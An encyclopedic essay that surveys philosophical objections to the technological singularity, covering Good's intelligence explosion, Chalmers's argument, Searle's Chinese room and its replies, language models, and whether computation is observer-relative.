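# Philosophers' critiques of the technological singularity

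## What the singularity predicts and where philosophers object

The technological singularity is the predicted point at which self-improving machines far surpass humans and human history changes course. It would result from an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and each generation repeats the step. Statisticians, computer scientists and inventors developed the idea, largely outside academic philosophy. The philosophers and cognitive scientists who later criticized it object to very different things. Some deny that a computer could have a mind. Others leave that question aside and doubt that machines will keep getting more intelligent in the way the prediction requires.

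### The prediction in its main forms

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the core argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early.

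The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wide use with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Because AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, he gave a range of dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described four possible routes: AI, large computer networks that might "wake up", people joined so closely with computers that together they counted as superhuman, and biological improvements to the human brain. Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he expected existing models of the world to stop working at that point, which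 makes detailed forecasts of what follows nearly worthless.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, starts from a much broader claim. He treats technology as an evolutionary process that continues biological evolution. In any such process, he argues, the best methods of one stage help to produce the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. A technology that becomes cheaper and more effective also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any single method eventually runs out (Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019), but he holds that another then replaces it and the growth continues. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns. His main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between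 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. After a century of such doubling, the rate would be about a thousand times higher, and the total progress would equal roughly 15,000 years at the starting rate. Kurzweil, who thinks the doubling also speeds up, estimated around 20,000 years' worth for the twenty-first century.

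Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps the two dates he gave in 2005. He predicts that a machine will pass a strict Turing test by 2029, conversing in writing so that nobody can tell it from a human, and that the singularity will follow around 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book, he chose the mid-2040s because by then the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. The 2024 book puts the doubling time of computing per dollar at about sixteen months, which is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001 but still exponential. In Kurzweil's singularity, unlike Good's, people take part by connecting their brains to AI and merging with it, which he expects to expand their intelligence and consciousness.

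The usual word for the product is "superintelligence". Vinge used it in 1993, and in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far outdoes even the most brilliant people at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. The definition doesn't specify what such an intellect consists of. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned to the practical question of whether people could build a "seed" AI, a starting system that improves itself, in a way that lets them survive the explosion. His later definition covers "many" domains because, as the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) explained, computers have long beaten people in single ones, from arithmetic to chess. Wilks also complained that Bostrom offered no detailed diagnosis of how AI works.

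Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, ranks below superintelligence. This standard is hard to define. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion course on Bostrom's book, noted that if "human level" meant replacing most human workers, farm machinery would have met it long ago.

The meaning of "singularity" has also broadened. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable results, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. The strict sense combines the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on the computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the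 next one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. This is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, but speed could still rise a long way before reaching the physical limit. He uses the word in a moderate sense, for Good's intelligence explosion with or without infinite speed. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, he described one steep exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is closer to the loose sense.

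### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers turned Good's few lines into an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for systems at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In plain words the argument runs:

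1. Human-level AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. If it exists, AI above the human level will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI above the human level exists, superintelligence will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So superintelligence will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far more cautious timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010, he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, but that he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

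A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately avoids defining it as anything that would prevent a singularity, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty. In the symposium on Chalmers's paper, which Awret introduced, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) pointed out that the likelihood of superintelligence depends on how likely the defeaters are, and the argument gives no figure for that. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), made the less fair complaint that Chalmers refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ or AI++, though the paper defines all three.

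Chalmers supports the first premise with an emulation argument. He argues that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws, and that people will before long be able to emulate it. To emulate the brain is to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and such an emulation would be human-level AI. He thinks emulation will be possible because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, and a close enough simulation of them will emulate any machine. He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without intelligence or foresight, intelligent designers should be able to do the same, and faster.

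Each claim in the emulation argument has its opponents. The philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, to argue that humans are more than any machine. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the physicist Roger Penrose denied that a computer could ever emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't require the AI to be a computer. Penrose thinks the brain uses special quantum processes, but if so, engineers might build devices that use them too. This reply preserves the premise but somewhat weakens the forecasts, because Vinge and Kurzweil based their dates on the progress of ordinary computing. The remaining objection is that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways that no one could reproduce. Chalmers sees little evidence for this view but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

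The second premise depends on how people get to human-level AI. Chalmers argues that they will use an "extendible" method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction isn't extendible, and he concedes that brain emulation isn't either, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. So brain emulation, which gives the first premise its strongest support, can't by itself support the second, although emulated researchers on fast hardware might speed up the search for a better method. Machine learning does look extendible, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer.

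The third premise applies Good's reasoning one generation at a time. If the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some margin, and each system can create another that exceeds it by at least the same margin, enough repetitions produce superintelligence. This assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this thesis the most promising part of the argument to challenge.

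To answer critics who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, Chalmers rebuilds the argument around a specific capacity, such as programming, where better programmers can create still better ones. That capacity would then grow explosively, along with any other ability that rises with it. This version relies less on a disputed concept, but it also shows how much the argument depends on correlations between abilities. Skill in science might well rise with skill in programming, but Chalmers finds it less obvious that the capacity to be happy would.

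### Computation, functionalism and representation

Many of the philosophical objections turn on what a computer is. Computation, in the relevant sense, is the step-by-step manipulation of symbols by fixed rules. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract device for it, now called a Turing machine. A head moves along a tape of squares and reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules fixes what it writes, which way it moves and which internal state it enters next. Suppose that the tape holds three strokes, a plus sign and two more strokes, with blank squares on either side. Five rules are enough to add the numbers:

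- In state A, on a stroke: leave it, move right, stay in A.
- In state A, on the plus sign: replace it with a stroke, move right, go to state B.
- In state B, on a stroke: leave it, move right, stay in B.
- In state B, on a blank: move left, go to state C.
- In state C, on a stroke: erase it and stop.

The machine starts in state A on the leftmost stroke. It replaces the plus sign with a stroke, making six in a row, then runs to the end, steps back and erases one. Five strokes remain, which is the sum of three and two. None of the rules refers to numbers, and a person could follow them perfectly without knowing that the rules perform addition. Machines with longer tables of rules can do harder computations. Given enough tape and time, some Turing machine can compute whatever an ordinary digital computer can.

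The table is abstract. A physical system implements it when the system's states correspond to those in the table and each leads to the next as the rules require. Transistors can do this, and so can a clerk with a pencil. Philosophers disagree about how strict the correspondence has to be and whether it exists without someone to interpret the system.

Computational functionalism is the view that a system has a mind if it carries out the right computation, whatever it is made of. On this view, a silicon copy of a brain's computation would think and feel as the original does. Chalmers accepts something close to this. He thinks a system that duplicates a person's internal computational structure, as well as the person's outputs, will also duplicate the important inner aspects of mentality.

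A mental representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. The belief that a shop is open, for example, is about the shop and is false if the shop has closed. The strokes on the tape stand for numbers too, but only because people read them that way. One of the main disputes between functionalists and their critics is whether a machine's internal states could stand for anything without such a reader.

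### Performance, minds and runaway progress

Much of the debate mixes together three questions. Will machines outperform humans at intellectual work? Will those machines have minds, with understanding or consciousness? Will each generation of machines quickly produce a better one? Answering yes to one doesn't require answering yes to the others. A machine might outdo every mathematician without experiencing anything, and machines might equal humans and then improve only slowly.

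Chalmers deliberately keeps the question of whether machines have minds out of his argument. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers responds by stipulating that intelligence, for this argument, is a matter of behaviour and dispositions to behave, which he identifies by a system's physical outputs. Systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. This approach has a precedent in Turing, who, as Good (1962) noted in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, set metaphysics aside by defining thinking as the ability to answer questions in a way that resembles a human being's.

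Not everyone who predicts a singularity can make the same move. Kurzweil promises people an expanded consciousness, and that promise would fail if the nonbiological part of a merged mind had no experiences, even if every forecast about computing power came true. Vinge named the arguments of Penrose and Searle together as reasons why the singularity might never happen. They are quite different threats on Chalmers's definition of intelligence, because Penrose's argument, if sound, limits what computers can do, while Searle's doesn't change how they behave.

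The main families of objection divide as follows.

| Objection | Question it addresses | What follows if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating a mind is not having one | Minds | Machines could still act superintelligently |
| A machine computes only in the eyes of its users | Minds | Computation alone could not explain a mind; machine outputs stay the same |
| Human thought goes beyond anything computable | Performance | Digital computers have a ceiling; other devices might not |
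| Thought needs meaning, language or representations that computers lack | Minds, and performance where the critic predicts failures | Depends on whether the missing element affects behaviour |
| Human minds depend on inborn structure | Performance | Learning from data alone falls short, unless designers build the structure in |
| Machines cannot be autonomous | Performance for long unsupervised work; minds for having ends of one's own | Machines without ends of their own could still do the work |
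| Gains in intelligence shrink or stall | Runaway progress | AI could pass humans without an explosion |
| The forecast rests on faith or on bad extrapolation | The grounds for belief in all three | The dates lose their support, but the event remains possible |

Some critics hold that intelligent performance depends on understanding, so a machine without understanding must eventually fail at something people can do. This is a prediction about behaviour, and the record of actual systems can count against it. I. J. Good would have agreed that understanding is necessary, since he had little doubt that an ultraintelligent machine would need some physical embodiment of meaning as well as of memory, but he thought engineers could supply it.

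That record has changed fast. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. In mathematics, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. Anyone who held that such work requires understanding must now either accept that the models have some or explain how they do the work without it. Searle's position is easier to maintain because he never based it on a limit to what machines could do.

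## Searle's objection that simulating a mind is not having one

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that a computer could do everything a person does and still understand nothing, because it only follows a program, which is never enough for understanding. So he thought that arguments about whether computers would outdo people missed the point. He first made this case against the AI research of the 1970s, and in 1999 he used it against Kurzweil's version of the singularity.

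### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked a view he called strong AI, that a suitably programmed computer literally understands and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A person asked whether the man ate the hamburger can infer that he didn't. Schank's program could give the same answer, and supporters of strong AI took this to mean that it understood the story.

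Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background information, a story, and questions about the story, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good, and he gets so good at following them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese. If people also give him stories and questions in English, he answers equally well, and he understands them. In the Chinese case he does everything that a computer programmed to answer such questions does, so he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

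According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle published a general version in 1984, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
3. Formal rules for handling symbols neither constitute mental content nor suffice for it.
4. So a program by itself neither constitutes a mind nor suffices for one.

Formal rules pick out symbols by shape alone, as the Turing machine's rules for adding strokes do. A state has content, which philosophers call intentionality, if it is about something, as a mental representation is. Searle uses the room to support the premise that formal rules don't suffice for content, since the man has all the rules but still lacks the content.

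Searle thought it obvious that machines can think, because brains are machines. He also thought that people might build a thinking machine, perhaps out of different materials, if it had the brain's power to cause mental states. He compared this to whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis, a question only research can settle. But he denied that the program could be the source of that power. The same program can run on water pipes, or on a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum showed how to build from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, and Searle thought it obvious that neither would understand Chinese.

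### The man and the system

Critics most often reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. On this view, known as the systems reply, he doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. These critics accept that programs are formal and that minds have content. They reject the claim that formal rules can't suffice for content, because they think Searle looked for understanding in the man when he should have looked for it in the whole system.

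Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. If he doesn't understand, Searle said, the system can't either, because it is just a part of him.

That last step doesn't follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that modules in the brain solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch one couldn't solve such an equation, so a part of a person can do things that the person can't. Another philosopher, David Cole, imagines the people outside asking how tall the speaker is or what the speaker had for breakfast. The Chinese answers would express memories and opinions that came from the program rather than from Searle, so if anyone understands them,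 it is someone other than Searle. On this "virtual mind" version of the reply, running the program creates a second mind, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about what that mind understands.

Searle's better answer was that the only reason to believe the system understands is that it gives the right outputs, and the two sides disagree about whether the right outputs are enough. One can also describe a stomach as processing information, but nobody thinks a stomach understands anything. I think neither the man's ignorance nor the systems reply settles whether formal rules are sufficient for content.

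### Robots, simulated brains and replaced neurons

Supporters of the robot reply concede more. They agree that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, and they propose to put it in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with actual hamburgers. Searle noticed that by adding causal links to the world, they grant that formal rules are not enough. They therefore leave the three premises unchallenged and deny only that these count against a machine with a body as well as a program.

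Searle responded by imagining the room inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from a television camera, and some of those he sends out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected in 1980 that a man shuffling symbols may be the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, and that this doesn't show every link would be wrong. Fodor and others later developed theories in which a state gets its content from its causal connections with what it represents. On such a theory, a robot's inner state could represent hamburgers whatever the robot was made of. Searle never accepted these theories and continued to tie meaning to consciousness. At this point the disagreement is about what content is, which the Chinese room thought experiment can't settle.

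The brain-simulator reply supposes a program that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions. If any formal structure suffices for mental content, this one should, so the reply denies Searle's premise that none does. In response, Searle imagined a man operating a set of water pipes with a connection for every synapse. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He said the pipes copy the pattern of the firings but leave out the brain's power to cause mental states.

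This example has less support than the original one. Searle could say from his own experience that he didn't understand Chinese in the room, but nobody can say what it is like to be the pipes, so the argument depends on the intuition that plumbing can't think. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared such intuitions to those of someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker concluded from this that a process may be unrecognisable when slowed down enough.

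Gradual replacement is harder for Searle to answer. In this thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the old neurons did. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the case in 1980 and said that, on Searle's view, the person would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Chalmers finds it implausible that a basic mental property could disappear this way. Kurzweil's version begins with cochlear implants, which already do part of the work of hearing.

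Searle told Kurzweil that the argument from replacing neurons with chips gives up the claim that only the computation matters. He had no objection in principle to hardware that duplicates the brain's power to cause consciousness. If the chips do that, the mind survives and all of Searle's premises stand. If they match only the neurons' inputs and outputs, someone who says that the mind survives must hold that formal organisation is enough for a mind, which Searle denied. Someone who says that it doesn't survive must accept that it fades away at some stage without the person noticing anything they can report. Searle never explained when that would happen.

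Other critics attack the premise that programs are purely formal. A program on a shelf is, but a running program is a physical process in which voltages switch transistors. Chalmers parodies Searle's argument with a recipe: recipes are purely formal, formal rules don't suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe can't be enough to make a cake. Searle had already pointed out that any physical feature peculiar to one machine will be missing from some other machine that runs the same program. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks that silicon does the understanding. It is no answer to Chalmers, who attributes the mind to the pattern of causes that every machine running the program must share. (Searle later argued that a machine computes only relative to an observer, which is a separate argument.)

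### Searle's review of Kurzweil

Searle's essay "I Married a Computer", published in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, reviewed Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which "spiritual" meant conscious. Kurzweil predicted that within a few decades people would have their brains scanned and "downloaded" onto better hardware and live on as software, with backup copies in case of accidents.

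One of the book's examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Searle called it a "total misunderstanding of computers" to think, as he suspected most people did, that the same sort of thing was going on inside the machine as inside Kasparov, only better. Kasparov was consciously studying a board and planning a strategy, whereas Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, following moves and countermoves to twelve levels and in some positions as far as forty moves ahead. Its programmers had designed a function that scored each final position, giving a low number if the machine lost its queen and a high one if it took its opponent's. IBM claimed the function used about 8,000 factors, including how freely the pieces could move and where the pawns stood. The machine then scored the earlier positions according to where they led, and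 picked the move with the highest score.

Searle argued that the symbols in this process need not stand for chess pieces and could equally well stand for baseball plays or dance steps. He adapted his earlier example into the Chess Room, in which a man who doesn't know chess looks up symbols in a book, hands back other symbols, and wins games without knowing that he is playing any. Turing had written a chess program for a person to carry out on paper in the 1940s, and that person didn't need to know chess either. Searle added that Kasparov's real opponent was a team of engineers. That is fair for Deep Blue, whose engineers designed its way of judging positions, but less so for a program that learns its own. The Chess Room argument still applies to such a program, because a man could follow the learned rules without understanding them.

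Searle accused Kurzweil of confusing the simulation of a process, which models it in symbols, with its duplication, which produces it. He thought expecting a simulation of the brain's processes to be conscious was as mistaken as expecting a perfect computer simulation of the stomach to digest a pizza.

Searle's comparison with digestion illustrates his view more than it supports it, because some properties do survive simulation. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, gives real answers. Chalmers's test is whether a property depends only on how a system's parts are organised. If it does, a simulation that reproduces the organisation also has the property. Digestion fails this test because it requires particular chemicals to act on food. Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether consciousness fails it too.

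Searle's 1980 argument also doesn't support the conclusion about consciousness in his 1999 essay. The man in the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is fully conscious, so his ignorance can't show that running a program produces no consciousness. For that, Searle relied on the claim that specific biological processes in the brain cause consciousness. He admitted that he couldn't prove that a computer, or even his chair, isn't conscious, but said that neurobiology ruled the idea out. Yet in the same essay he wrote that people have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness. If so, neurobiology gives little basis for ruling out a conscious computer so confidently, though Searle was right that faster chips are no evidence that a computer is conscious.

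### What Searle grants

For the sake of argument, Searle accepts everything Kurzweil says about the growth of computing power, and that computers "both can and will do everything he says they can and will do". He objects that these successes are irrelevant to consciousness and cognition. He even allows that a chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov in a metaphorical sense, because it produces better results. Chalmers's argument for superintelligence requires only this sense of intelligence, so an intelligence explosion could happen even if Searle is right.

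The philosopher J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, draws a stronger conclusion by combining the Chinese room with two other arguments, one about consciousness and one about mathematical insight. He infers that there will always be a "humanity gap", so that a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone. This is a forecast of performance, and the Chinese room can't support it, because Searle's story begins by supposing that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's.

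Searle's objection counts much more strongly against the promise of living on as software. If a program isn't enough for a mind, a person who is scanned, copied and then destroyed has died, even though the copy will say that the transfer worked. Kurzweil expected people to accept such claims. Searle replied that he could already program his computer to print "I am conscious". He also raised a problem that remains even if the copy does have a mind. If someone makes a thousand copies of himself, it is unclear whether they are all him and which of them owns his house.

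### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil's letter and Searle's response appeared in The New York Review of Books in May 1999. Kurzweil said that he had used Deep Blue to show how differently people and machines played chess. Searle quoted a passage in which Kurzweil suggested that one could say Deep Blue was really thinking and Kasparov wasn't, since Kasparov had little time to think. On the central issue, Kurzweil gave the systems reply, which holds that the man is only the central processing unit and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes he would have to make. Kurzweil added that he understood English although none of his neurons did. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he can't get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole computer can't either. But this answer repeats Searle's premise and doesn't address the neurons, which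 are also parts that understand nothing.

Kurzweil also considered the thought experiment contradictory, since a competent questioner would soon expose anything that didn't really understand the language. This assumes that the room could perform as described only if something in it understood the language. Searle's opponents may believe that, but Searle doesn't, and Kurzweil gave no argument for it in the letter. His remark that the man would need millions of years to follow the program is true but irrelevant, since Searle said he had never supposed that anyone could actually do it.

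Kurzweil claimed that he was describing "functionally equivalent re-creation" rather than simulation. His example was a well-designed artificial stomach, which really would digest a pizza. Searle replied that the phrase hides the distinction between simulating a mind and having one. His calculator is functionally equivalent to him in producing sums, but it doesn't follow that it has the conscious thoughts he has while adding. The stomach example supports Searle, because an artificial stomach digests by doing something physical to food, which software alone can't do. If artificial brains are like artificial stomachs, then the hardware matters, but Kurzweil had said that people would be "software, not hardware".

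The roboticist Hans Moravec took Kurzweil's side in *Letter from Hans Moravec* (1999), which described a chasm between the intuitions of traditional philosophy of mind and what the new sciences of mind had found. He thought people should attribute mental states to machines for the same reasons they attribute them to each other, a version of what Searle called the other minds reply. Searle answered that he was asking what people have when they have a mind, not how anyone knows that other people have one. He thought a mind had to be more than a computation with the right output.

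### Neural networks and the Church-Turing thesis

Kurzweil had pointed out that some computers use neural networks, which imitate certain features of the brain, instead of manipulating symbols. Searle dismissed this in a few lines of his 1999 review, writing that the Church-Turing thesis, "a mathematical result", shows that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can.

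The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person could work out by following a definite step-by-step method. Almost everyone accepts it, but nobody can prove it in the ordinary mathematical way, because "definite step-by-step method" is an informal idea. Kurzweil's book misstated the thesis as the claim that algorithms can solve every problem a human can, and Searle rightly corrected him. The thesis also doesn't cover everything that one might call a neural network. The mathematicians Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that some idealised networks, whose connection strengths are real numbers of unlimited precision, can compute things that no Turing machine can.

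Searle's argument needs only the more modest fact that neural networks run on digital computers are programs. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The numbers have a limited number of digits, so a person with enough paper and time could do all of it by hand. A network's weights could therefore replace the rulebook in the Chinese room, and the man would still know no Chinese.

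This brings back the Chinese room argument without answering the objections to it. Copeland finds another mistake in Searle's inference from the man to the network. The man simulates the network and doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the network doesn't understand it either. But Searle himself insists that a simulation can lack properties of the thing it simulates. A network built from physical units, whether cells or some new material, might have causal powers that the man's arithmetic lacks. Searle can still say that the network's computation alone wouldn't be the source of its understanding, but this again relies on his premise that formal rules never suffice for content.

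### The Chinese room and language models

Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, have made conversations like the one Searle imagined common, but philosophers still haven't settled the argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" over whether a model understands what it reads and writes. It pairs the Chinese room with the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese will never learn what the words refer to. For words to acquire meaning, some of them have to connect with something outside language.

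Searle said that computers have rules for symbols but no meanings. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, an essay for general readers, argues that language models do represent meanings. A simple chart could plot animals by how deadly and how fast they are, with the rattlesnake at (8, 3) and the tiger at (10, 10). During training, a language model builds a similar map with thousands of dimensions, in which "shoe" ends up closer to "boot" than to "tree". This is a real difference from Schank's program, whose programmers built its database by hand. But on its own, the map relates words only to other words, as Harnad's dictionary does. The essay then turns to models that can identify an apple through a phone's camera. These are working examples of the robot reply, so Searle's answer about the camera and Fodor's objection to that answer both still apply.

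Some newer arguments that language models lack understanding don't depend on the Chinese room. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it can't plausibly have. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from these outputs, so their conclusion, like Searle's, doesn't imply that the models are useless. In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) argues that consciousness, which Searle tied to meaning, wouldn't by itself make a model mean anything by its words. He supports this with a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs. The Chinese room suggests the same conclusion, since the man in it is conscious and the symbols still mean nothing to him.

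*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the usual replies dispute who or what in the room understands without defining understanding, so Searle can always say that it isn't real understanding. It also notes that a Chinese questioner could ask the room to add or multiply any numbers. No finite list of stored answers could cover every such question, so the rulebook would have to contain a general method for arithmetic. This usefully corrects the popular picture of the room as a giant phrasebook, but Searle's own argument allows the man any program, including one that does arithmetic.

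The demand for a definition is harder to dismiss. If a machine could use language as well as people do in every situation and still not understand it, no test could detect the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an evolutionary puzzle. Natural selection acts on behaviour, so it is unclear why it would have favoured real understanding over a perfect imitation. Searle could reply that evolution keeps whatever working mechanism happens to arise, and that in animals this mechanism may have involved understanding, even if engineers can now get the same behaviour without it.

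## Whether a machine computes only in the eyes of its users

The Chinese room argument takes it for granted that computers follow formal rules. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle gave up even that assumption. He now held that nothing in a machine's physics makes it a handler of symbols, and that it computes only because people treat it as computing. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, reconstructs the later argument roughly like this:

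1. Computation consists in handling symbols, such as the 0s and 1s on a Turing machine's tape.
2. Being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. A physical state is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one.
3. So computation, too, exists only relative to someone.

Searle called something observer-relative if it exists only because people treat it a certain way. Money is the usual example, since a piece of paper is worth ten dollars only because people accept it as worth that much. Minds are different, because a person with a toothache is in pain whatever anyone else thinks. If computation is observer-relative and minds aren't, computation can't be what makes something a mind.

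Searle's later argument, that a machine computes only relative to its users, goes further than his Chinese room, which at most shows that running a program isn't enough for understanding. If the later argument is right, nobody could discover that the brain is a digital computer, and Searle concluded that the claim has no clear sense. This is the most direct way to accuse singularity theorists of misunderstanding computation, because Kurzweil treats the brain's computing capacity as a natural quantity that engineers can match and then exceed.

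### One circuit, two functions

A computer's circuits carry voltages, which its users label as 0s and 1s. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use a gate with two inputs and one output to show how much a machine's computation depends on these labels. The gate's output is 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
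|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| Function | | AND | OR |

If 5 volts means 1, the gate's output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is the logical function AND. If 0 volts means 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, which is OR. The gate switches in the same way under both readings, and no measurement of it could show which is correct.

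Swapping the labels 0 and 1 doesn't always change the function a circuit computes. A full adder, for example, adds three binary digits and gives the total as a two-digit binary number. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout changes an input total of *n* to 3 − *n* and changes the output number in the same way, so the circuit adds correctly under either labelling. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer functions fit a circuit as it becomes more complex, but they point out that someone still has to choose which voltages count as the same.

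How voltage levels are grouped can matter more than which group is labeled 0 and which is labeled 1. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has discussed gates with three voltage levels. Suppose a gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If medium counts as 0 along with low, the gate computes AND. If medium counts as 1 along with high, it computes OR. High means 1 and low means 0 in both cases, so the difference is more than a swap of labels.

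Preston thinks Searle found something important but described it badly. Observation matters little here, since a chair that nobody has ever looked at or sat on is still a chair. A property that physics doesn't mention need not depend on observers either. Pumping isn't a term of physics, yet hearts pumped blood long before anyone noticed. Preston keeps a weaker claim, which he calls assignment-dependence. At some point a person must have decided which electronic states stand for 0 and which for 1, and nothing in the device made one choice better than the other.

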